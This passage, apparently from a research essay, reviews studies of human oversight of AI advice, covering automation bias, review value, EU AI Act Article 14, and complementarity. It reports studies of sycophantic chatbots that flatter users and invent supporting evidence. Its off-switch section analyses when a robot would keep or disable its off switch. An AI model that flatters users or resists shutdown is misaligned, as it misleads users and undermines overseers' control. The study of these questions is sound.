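The chatbot without instructions had about the same effect as the one researchers told to confirm people's guesses. The confidence figures are a little uncertain, because 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. But the gap in confidence is too large for the missing ratings to explain.

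Batista and Griffiths also prove that this can mislead someone who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the examples are unbiased. Say a user has seen some data $d_0$ and picks a hypothesis in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The chatbot then generates an example $d_1$ as if that hypothesis were true. Across many such users, the examples come out exactly as often as their current beliefs predict, whatever the truth is, so their average belief in any hypothesis $h$ stays where it was:

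$$\mathbb{E}[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)] = p(h\mid d_0)$$

Each individual user still tends to become more confident, because she keeps seeing examples that came from her own guess.

Two obvious remedies are to stop chatbots from stating falsehoods and to warn users about sycophancy. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated both in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their users follow Bayes' rule and start undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth 60% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot instead reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, making it up if necessary.

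When the chatbot was impartial, users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. When it was always sycophantic but they believed it was impartial, half did. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because it could still choose truths that supported the user's view. Users who were warned about the sycophancy did far better, though a few still ended up sure of the false claim. They were more at risk from a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds than from an impartial one. Above that level, the sycophancy was easier to spot and they stopped trusting the chatbot.

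Real users may be slow to notice when a chatbot is agreeing with their mistakes. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students tried to fix faulty machine learning programs, once with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and once with one that corrected them. They achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and only seven described a difference related to agreement. The correcting chatbot had an unusual advantage, however, because another model with access to the solutions identified the student's mistaken beliefs for it.

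Unearned confidence can also change what people do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Agreement isn't the only source of such confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could consult AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", made more mistakes and felt more confident.

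The largest of these experiments, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had more favourable results. Each of its 1,510 participants did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning and then made their choice, either directly or after a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by about 0.2 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations and certainty rose by 0.14. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

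The echo calculation helps explain why this result differs from the number puzzle. A chatbot that echoes only part of the time still passes on some information, and here 38% of the chatbot's considerations went against the person's leaning. In the number puzzle, sequences chosen to fit a guess gave people no reason to doubt it. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of considerations supporting it to 77%. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, this one did not move people away from their leanings on average. It also seems to have reduced errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, and it raised certainty more.

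It is unclear whether users would choose the more informative adviser. Participants in that experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. But when Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with versions of their model, the version told to put accuracy first got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. People became less confident in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% for the model without special instructions. Its instructions may also have made it sound colder, so the low ratings don't prove that people disliked the disagreement.

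## When the person always accepts the recommendation

If the radiologist in the mammogram example accepts every recommendation, whatever the image shows, the pair scores 80 out of 100. The system scores 80 by itself. She corrects none of its 20 mistakes, so her review adds only delay and the cost of her time. This is the mirror image of the argument about the always-agreeing adviser:

1. Reviewing recommendations is valuable only through the decisions it changes.
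2. Under unconditional acceptance, a disposition to accept every recommendation, review changes no decision.
3. So the review has no value, and it costs something.

The conclusion is only about what the person adds to the system. The person may still get many more answers right with the system than without it, in this case ten more per 100.

Accepting every recommendation can be the best policy for someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones. The system is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If the decision maker can't tell which 20, she does better by always accepting the recommendation than by tossing a coin or insisting on her own view.

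### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates the value of letting a person block a machine's actions. The paper is about when a robot has reason to let someone switch it off, but the calculation applies to any system whose proposals need approval.

Let $U$ be the value to the person of an act the robot is considering. The robot doesn't know $U$, which may be negative. It can act at once, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the act and wait. If the person allows the act whenever $U$ is positive and blocks it whenever $U$ is negative, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The veto therefore adds

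$$V = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Suppose 90% of the proposed acts gain 10 points and the other 10% lose 50. A robot that always acts averages 9 − 5 = 4 points per proposed act. If a person blocks every harmful act, the average rises to 9, so the veto is worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning appears in the theorem that free information never hurts an ideal reasoner, because the robot learns from the person's response whether $U$ is positive.

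If no act is ever harmful, there is nothing to block and $V$ is zero. A veto is also worthless if harmful acts occur but the person lets them through. The formula above doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the person vetoes correctly. A more general version replaces the assumption with $\pi(U)$, the probability that the person allows an act worth $U$:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

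If the person always accepts, $\pi(U)$ is always 1, so waiting earns 4 points, the same as acting at once. If the harmful share were 20% instead of 10%, acting would lose 2 points on average. A robot with no supervisor should then stay switched off, but a robot that waits for approval from someone who approves everything would still act. So a reviewer who always accepts can be worse than no reviewer if an organisation uses a bad system only because it expects her to catch the mistakes.

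Blocking acts at random doesn't help either. Someone who blocks half of them regardless of $U$ cuts the original 4 points to 2. Real reviewers fall somewhere between perfect and random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them as people who err more often when less is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The person never errs at $\beta = 0$, and her choices approach a coin toss as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 50$ in the original example, she blocks 73% of the harmful acts but also 45% of the beneficial ones, which lowers the average from 4 points to 3.6. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

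A robot that is certain about $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the person might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot facing a fallible person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a very uncertain robot defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

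### A record of acceptance

Someone who has accepted every recommendation so far may still be prepared to reject one. Suppose a system errs in 1% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of the errors and never rejects a correct recommendation. On average she overrides the system once in 200 cases, so the chance that she accepts 200 recommendations in a row is

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

A reviewer who halves the error rate can still have the same record as someone who approves everything without reading it. She has a 5% chance of accepting even 600 recommendations in a row.

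A manager can distinguish a reviewer who checks recommendations from one who always accepts them much faster by planting some that the manager knows are wrong. With ten planted errors, a reviewer who catches half of all errors has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all ten, while one who always accepts is certain to miss them all. At a 1% error rate, it would take about 1,000 ordinary cases to produce ten errors, and the manager might never find out which cases they were.

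Errors planted to test a reviewer have to resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer may catch an absurd recommendation and miss a plausible one. The manager should also count how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations, since someone who rejected half of all recommendations at random would catch about half of the planted errors. Someone has to stop any planted error the reviewer accepts before it affects a patient or a defendant. Reviewers who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, which may improve their work but would make the test a poor measure of their normal behaviour.

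RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia, predicts whether prison inmates will reoffend. Its users agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. These figures suggest over-reliance but don't prove it, since an 18% chance of reoffending may justify a high-risk rating if most inmates' chances are much lower. But the interface probably encourages agreement, because users see the system's assessment before pressing a button to validate or modify it, and never have to state their own judgement.

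### How people review recommendations

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, is one reason why review may fail to improve decisions. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that frequent intervention can also fail to improve them. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American school students had ranked in a maths test, using a short profile of each student. Participants chose whether to get a prediction from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, and the other could adjust it first.

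Letting people adjust the model's predictions raised the share of choices in the model's favour from 66% to 73%. It also slightly increased the average error in predicting a student's rank, from 17.4 percentiles for unchanged predictions to 18.0 for adjustable ones.

The participants changed 63% of the predictions, so they were not accepting every recommendation. But they changed 60% of the predictions with large errors, compared with 64% of the rest, and they made smaller adjustments to the ones with large errors. A veto used this way has little value in the off-switch game, because it depends too weakly on whether the proposal is bad.

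The participants may have had nothing to add. They had the same profiles as the model, no special knowledge of American schools and no feedback. A misleading profile probably caused errors in both the model's predictions and the participants'. A reviewer with information that the system lacks could do better. The experiment did find a small automation bias: when participants made an adjustment, they changed the model's predictions by about 0.9 percentiles less than they changed other people's, although the two sets of predictions were nearly identical.

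Accurate systems also give people a reason to stop checking. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a recruiter can either accept the system's recommendation or make an effort to find the right answer. She makes the effort only if the expected gain outweighs it. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 point and checking subtracts 0.2. She then checks only if the recommendation has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the system is right 75% of the time, she checks everything and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85% of the time, she stops checking and gets 85% of decisions right.

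A better system can therefore lead to worse decisions. Yet the recruiter's payoff has risen from 0.80 to 0.85 points per decision. Her always accepting the recommendation is a problem for the employer only if the employer cares more about errors than she does, or less about her effort.

Dell’Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applicants on mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so the right answers were available. Recruiters worked without a system or with one of three systems, and their instructions stated how accurate it was. These are the estimated results:

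| System | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters clearly spent less time on each application with the 85% system than with the 75% one, but it is much less clear that this made their decisions worse. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence gave a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions also described the employer as "very pleased" with one system and "pleased" with the other.

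Collins draws almost the opposite lesson from the experiment. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, and the figures imply that roughly seven in ten of those rejections were mistakes. For this task, removing the recruiters would also have achieved 85% accuracy, at lower cost.

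The right answer is harder to define when the judgement is partly a matter of opinion. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals for a global health competition. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended whether each proposal should pass. Evaluators saw no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

Evaluators who did not see GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% with the recommendation alone and 75% with a rationale added. The rationale made the most difference when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds. In those cases, agreement was 24% without the recommendation, about 44% with the recommendation alone and about 56% with a rationale added. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

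More agreement isn't necessarily automation bias, because GPT-4 may have been right. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that evaluators made better decisions with GPT-4 than without it, but that adding rationales didn't improve decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Rationales made evaluators more likely to reject proposals that an independent expert panel would have let through, apparently because people read the rationale instead of checking the proposal. The versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no help, but in both, rationales led evaluators to accept more recommendations without improving their decisions.

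### Other reasons to keep the person

Even a reviewer who never changes a decision might be worth keeping for other reasons. The most common is accountability, the idea that someone should answer for a decision that harms a patient or sends a defendant to jail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a demanding version, in which the system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who signs without reading could refuse, but she doesn't understand what she is approving. Her signature gives people someone to blame, but the organisation could also do that by naming the manager who chose the system.

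Review might also deter careless design, since developers who expect someone to check their system's output have a reason to get it right. They only need to believe that a reviewer might catch and report errors, so a reviewer who secretly accepts everything could have some deterrent effect until the developers find out. But review can also make developers less careful, if they assume the reviewer will catch what they miss.

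A stronger objection is that the person may have contributed before the recommendation appeared. A physician who examines a patient and enters the findings supplies information that the system could not get by itself. If she then accepts whatever it recommends, her approval adds nothing, but her examination may have been essential. The mirror argument applies only to the approval. The examination is useful only if the findings are entered accurately, however, and some clinicians in the English chest pain clinics described patients' symptoms in whatever way would produce the recommendation they wanted.

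Accepting recommendations doesn't keep radiologists in practice at reading mammograms unaided, though some people defend review as a way to preserve that skill. To stay in practice, a radiologist has to reach her own answer, at least in some cases, before she sees the system's. Dell'Acqua cites earlier research in which delegating too much to machines eroded people's skills. The recruiter experiment can't confirm this, because each recruiter worked for only about an hour. Recruiters with the better system scored about two points higher than those with no system, a difference too small to rule out chance. Yet Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, a popular book quoted by Collins, that they became less skilled and made worse decisions than those with no system.

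The last reason is that the reviewer might step in during a rare system failure. She could then be valuable even if she has accepted thousands of good recommendations, because her acceptance depends on the system working. To step in, she must notice the failure, know what to do instead, and have the time and authority to do it. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment did not provide this safeguard, since they intervened less when the errors were large.

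Better systems make readiness harder to maintain. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that the more reliable a system is, the harder and more expensive it can be to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose each check costs $1 of a reviewer's time and always catches an error if there is one. Finding an error costs $100 on average if one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and $10,000 if one in 10,000 is. With the more reliable system, the reviewer also goes much longer without finding an error. Planted errors can help here too, because they give her something to find.

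### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, particularly when it supplies recommendations for human decisions.

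These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

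Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of overrides or require that overrides be correct. A provider could arguably comply even if the reviewer at a particular hospital or company accepted every recommendation, though a court might decide that such oversight is not "effective". In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants could change any prediction, yet they made the results slightly worse.

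Two of the article's aims may also conflict. GPT-4's written rationales made evaluators more likely to follow its recommendations without improving their decisions, even though a rationale seems a natural way to help people interpret a recommendation. Those rationales gave plausible arguments for the recommendation but didn't describe how the model had reached it, so other kinds of explanation might work better. An employer could test an explanation by planting errors and comparing how many its reviewers catch with and without it.

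## How disagreement raises or lowers accuracy

The freedom to override a system improves decisions only if people use it more often when the system is wrong. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, used simple arithmetic to show how much depends on this. In their example, a decision aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. The person considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but is no more likely to accept a good one than a bad one. After rejecting one, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, so she is right only 40% of the time. Her overall score is

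$$0.5\times 0.7 + 0.5\times 0.4 = 0.55$$

The decision maker would have done better by ignoring the aid (60%) or by always following it (70%). To match her unaided 60%, she would have to accept two thirds of its recommendations. The lost time explains part of this result. If she were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, she would score 65%, which is better than working alone but worse than the aid.

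Suppose she accepts 70% of the good recommendations and 30% of the bad ones. In 100 problems, she accepts 49 right answers, rejects 42 recommendations and solves 40% of those 42 problems herself, for a total of about 66 correct answers. She has a moderate ability to tell good advice from bad, but she is still less accurate than the aid. If she accepted 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, she would get 71% right, slightly more than the aid.

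The user could gain more from knowing her own limits. In another example, she predicts whether she will solve each problem before seeing any advice, and she is right 70% of the time. She works alone when she expects to succeed and otherwise takes the aid's answer. Of the 60 problems in 100 that she can solve, she keeps 42 and hands over 18. She also hands over 28 of the 40 that she would get wrong. The aid solves 70% of the 46 problems it receives, or about 32, which brings the total to about 74%. That is higher than her 60% alone or the aid's 70%, and she never has to evaluate a recommendation. The calculation assumes that predicting takes no time and that the aid does equally well on the problems she finds easy and hard.

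The assumption that the user's and the aid's errors are independent matters more than Lehner and colleagues suggest. They calculate a score of 67% when the aid can solve every problem the user can, and she again accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad. They call the effect of shared errors small, but they compare this score, which leaves out the penalty for lost time, with one that includes it. Without the penalty, the score would be 74% if the errors were independent, so shared errors lower it by about seven points. This strengthens their suggestion that designers may be wrong to make decision aids imitate human experts.

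### Two conditions for complementarity

The four-outcome table of who is right and who is wrong leads to exact conditions for any choice between two options. Let $a$ be the share of all cases in which only the system is right, and $b$ the share in which only the person is right. Let $h$ be the proportion of the $a$ cases in which the person ends up following the system, and $f$ the proportion of the $b$ cases in which she does. If agreed answers stand, then

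$$\text{gain over the person} = ah - bf$$

$$\text{gain over the system} = b(1-f) - a(1-h)$$

A person using decision support is more accurate than she would be alone if good advice corrects her in more cases than bad advice misleads her. She is more accurate than the system alone if she rejects bad advice in more cases than she rejects good advice. Complementarity, in which the person and system together are more accurate than either alone, requires both conditions.

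In the mammogram table, $a$ is 0.20 and $b$ is 0.10. If the radiologist follows 70% of the good advice that contradicts her and 20% of the bad, the pair scores 82, which is 14 − 2 = 12 points higher than she scores alone and 8 − 6 = 2 points higher than the system. If she follows both kinds equally often, so that $h=f=r$, the gains become $r(a-b)$ and $(1-r)(b-a)$, which can't both be positive. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad therefore can't achieve complementarity, however much advice she follows.

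The two gains always differ by $a-b$, the system's lead in accuracy over the person. When the system is more accurate, any pair that beats it also beats the person. Campagner and colleagues prove these results in a slightly different form. They call a positive gain over the person "Algorithmic Correction" and a positive gain over the system "Human Correction". In all seven of their clinical datasets, good advice corrected people more often than bad advice misled them. But people rejected more bad advice than good in only three of the datasets.

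The system was more accurate than the clinicians in all four of the other datasets. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the clinicians instead rejected too much good advice. When the system contradicted them, clinicians rejected between 85% and 91% of its bad advice, but also between 59% and 84% of its good advice, which was more common.

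Beating a more accurate system is harder because the person has fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject by mistake. To beat it, she must be more than $a/b$ times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice:

$$\frac{1-f}{1-h} > \frac{a}{b}$$

When the cases in which only the system is right outnumber those in which only the decision maker is right by four to one, a person who rejects 80% of the bad advice has to reject less than 20% of the good advice to be more accurate than the system alone. Recent models have made such ratios common. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that cases in which only the AI was right far outnumbered those in which only the human was right on most of its datasets, including hard science questions and questions that require searching for facts.

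Shared information makes complementarity even harder to achieve. In the model by Amin and colleagues, people who count shared evidence twice can achieve it only with systems whose ability falls within a certain range. That range narrows as the person and the system share more information, until it disappears.

### How people respond to contrary advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated all four quantities from ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos, judging online reviews and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. People and systems disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases only the system was right, and in 13% only the person was. People adopted the system's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was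 wrong. The two gains are therefore roughly

$$0.21\times 0.34 - 0.13\times 0.20 \approx +0.045$$

$$0.13\times 0.80 - 0.21\times 0.66 \approx -0.035$$

People with advice did about 4.5 percentage points better than people alone and about 3.5 points worse than the system alone. If they had resolved every disagreement correctly, they would have done 21 points better than people alone. These figures are only illustrative, because the inputs are rounded averages over very different tasks. For four of the datasets, the researchers also had to infer how often people changed their minds by comparing a group that received advice with one that didn't.

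### Discrimination and response bias

People can fall short in this way because they can't tell good advice from bad, or because they take too little or too much of it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates the two problems.

Imagine that each piece of contrary advice strikes the person as more or less convincing. Good advice tends to be more convincing than bad, but the two overlap. She follows any advice that is more convincing than some threshold. Her discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the average good and the average bad recommendation, measured in standard deviations. Her response bias, $c$, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If both kinds vary equally and follow a bell curve, then

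$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(h)+z(f)\,]$$

$z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means she follows good and bad advice equally often. A positive $c$ means she tends to keep her own answer, and a negative $c$ means she tends to switch.

The first row below uses the pooled figures from Berger and colleagues. The other rows use counts from three of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

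| | Good advice followed ($h$) | Bad advice followed ($f$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, pooled | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Knee injuries on MRI | 16% | 9% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 36% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 81% | 10% | 2.2 | 0.2 |

When the radiologists who classified knee injuries did change their minds, the quality of the advice had little to do with it. The orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures were far more selective about which advice they followed. They scored 79% alone and 88% with a system that scored 78% by itself. That study used only 12 images, so its figures are less certain than the others.

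Greater willingness to switch could bring people up to the level of a more accurate system, but they would need better discrimination to rise clearly above it. With the pooled figures and discrimination ($d'$) held at 0.43, the best threshold would have people follow the system in about 87% of disagreements. Their accuracy would then be about 8.5 points above that of the person alone, nearly twice the earlier gain, but only half a point above that of the system alone. If $d'$ rose to 1.1, the level in the colorectal study, the best threshold would put them about 12 points above the person and nearly 4 above the system.

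Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly separate two sources of lost accuracy. They compare a person's score with that of an ideal decision maker who follows the system equally often but in the best cases. In the mammogram example, a radiologist who settles the 30 disagreements by tossing a coin scores 75. An ideal reader who also followed the system 15 times would choose 15 of the 20 cases where it was right and score 85. The best possible score is 90. The radiologist therefore loses 10 points by failing to distinguish when the system is right and 5 by following it too seldom.

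Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. Participants also accepted slightly too much advice, which the original researchers had suspected was the problem, but this lowered accuracy very little. The same calculation with the pooled figures from Berger and colleagues shows a larger loss from taking too little advice (about 11 points) than from failing to tell good advice from bad (about 5 points). Telling people to trust the system more, or less, may therefore help one group of users and be useless to another.

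In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated face recognition system. Those who said they trusted the system improved more with its help, but they also seemed more likely to endorse its mistakes. On average, both they and the other participants were less accurate than the system alone.

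### Can confidence settle a disagreement?

The natural rule of following whichever is more confident, the person or the system, can fail even if each one's confidence exactly matches its accuracy. Suppose each gives every answer with either 80% or 60% confidence, and over 400 cases their answers turn out as follows.

| | Cases | Person right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% sure | 100 | 100 | 100 |
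| Only the person 80% sure | 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Only the system 80% sure | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| Both 60% sure | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In an example with 400 cases, a person is 80% sure of her answer in 200 and right in 160 of those. She is 60% sure in the other 200 and right in 120. A decision support system has the same record, so both are perfectly calibrated and each is right in 280 cases (70%). But following whichever is surer gives only 270 right answers (67.5%): 100 when both are 80% sure, 60 when only the person is, 60 when only the system is, and 50 when both are 60% sure. Each one's confidence matches its accuracy overall, but when their confidence differs, the less sure one is right more often.

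*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities from two or more agents into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate agent, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same agent. The theorem doesn't show that such situations are common, and a rule that fails in one hospital could work well in another. But it does mean that people have to learn something about how the person's errors are related to the system's. One arrangement with a guarantee is to let one agent decide and have the other step in only to correct obvious errors.

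A person who is generally a worse forecaster than a formula can still be right to overrule it. In a famous example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. This is a reason to doubt a claim by Lehner and colleagues, who thought it implausible that a less accurate person could tell a more accurate aid's good advice from its bad before working on the problem independently. To do so, the person only needs to recognise some of the situations in which the aid fails.

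People may be able to learn what those situations are. On some of the datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the errors fell into recognisable groups. People caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a chatbot steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address. The AI caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links disguised as educational resources. But each dataset had only 5 to 14 cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, so these patterns may not hold with more data. Lehner and colleagues also cite a 1987 experiment in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked greatly improved its users' performance. They suggest that an aid could flag cases where its advice deserves less weight, such as when much of the data is missing.

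### Asking a second person to break the tie

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", a procedure in which no one has to judge advice. A person and a system decide separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

If everyone's errors are independent, its accuracy is easy to calculate. Let both people be right with probability $p$ and the system with probability $q$. Then the final answer is right with probability

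$$pq + p(1-q)p + (1-p)qp$$

These terms cover the cases where the first person and the system are both right, where only the first person is, and where only the system is. The last two also require the tie-breaker to be right. With $p=0.7$ and $q=0.8$, the result is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. A majority vote among three such people would score 78%. The procedure beats a single person whenever the system is better than a coin toss, and it beats the system whenever

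$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Two people who are each right 70% of the time could therefore improve on any system with an accuracy of up to about 84%.

On the ten real datasets, the procedure scored 4.45 percentage points higher on average than people who received the system's advice. It scored higher on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, although the smallest difference is too small to mean much. Tie-breakers sided with the system in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, compared with 34% for people with advice. But when the system was wrong, tie-breakers sided against it in only 47% of disagreements, while people with advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. Cases that mislead a system are often difficult for people too, so a second person is likely to make the same mistake.

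Tie-breakers improve mainly by agreeing with the system more often, because they have no earlier answer of their own to defend. In signal detection terms, $c$ falls from 0.6 to −0.3. A tie-breaker who follows 71% of the good answers and 53% of the bad ones has a $d'$ of about 0.5, hardly better than the 0.4 of people with advice. On the pooled figures, tie-breakers are about 8 points more accurate than a single person, which is almost exactly what that person would gain by accepting every recommendation.

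*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on six datasets that overlap with these ten only in the faked videos, supports this reading. The procedure beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the system alone in every dataset. People's errors were too similar for a second opinion to help as much as the formula predicts. The procedure therefore seems most useful where a person has to approve every decision and would otherwise reject too much good advice.

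The procedure's accuracy also depends on the tie-breaker's competence. In 16 further comparisons with people who received an explanation of the system's answer or other extra information about it, the tie-breaking procedure did worse in three. All three used a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, where the system was right 87% of the time but people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a person breaking a tie did little better than chance. People who saw the system's answer along with its accuracy had good reason to follow it, and they beat the procedure by about six points.

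Employers can choose who breaks the ties. In five datasets, the researchers divided people into low, middle and high performers. When a low performer went first, the procedure scored 17 points higher than that person did with advice if the tie-breaker was a high performer, but one point lower if the tie-breaker was another low performer. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first assessment and senior doctors settle only the disagreements.

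In these studies, researchers combined judgments that people had made separately, without knowing each other's answers, so nobody actually broke a tie. A real tie-breaker would know from being asked that the case is disputed, and might therefore take more care or become more cautious.

### The cost of settling disagreements

The tie-breaking procedure needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On average, it raises accuracy by 4.45 percentage points and requires an extra judgment in about a third of cases, which is roughly one more correct decision for every seven or eight extra judgments. That gain may justify the added expense in diagnosing skin cancer but not in sorting beer reviews.

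Ordinary advice has a similar cost in the time people spend on disagreements, which is easier to overlook because it needs no second person. If each disagreement takes up time worth $k$ correct decisions, then

$$\text{net gain over the person} = ah - bf - k(a+b)$$

With the pooled figures, the advice has a net benefit only if $k$, the cost of settling a disagreement as a share of what a correct decision is worth, is below about 0.13. Above that, people would be better off without the advice, even though it makes them more accurate.

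Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that a system should sometimes withhold its advice. Suppose the system disagrees with an expert and has a 60% chance of being right, and the expert has a 30% chance of following its advice whether or not it is right. Giving the advice then adds 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06 correct decisions on average. If the interruption is as bad as losing 0.1 correct decisions, the system should withhold the advice. An expert's stubbornness is therefore a reason not to give advice, because she spends time on it and then usually rejects it.

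One method learns when to offer advice from records of an expert's decisions, confidence and past responses to advice. In simulations that combined real data with models of human behaviour, it added more value than systems trained only for accuracy, without making experts worse off. But it has to predict which advice each expert will accept, and those predictions might be less reliable for real doctors than for simulated ones.

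### Which disagreements deserve attention

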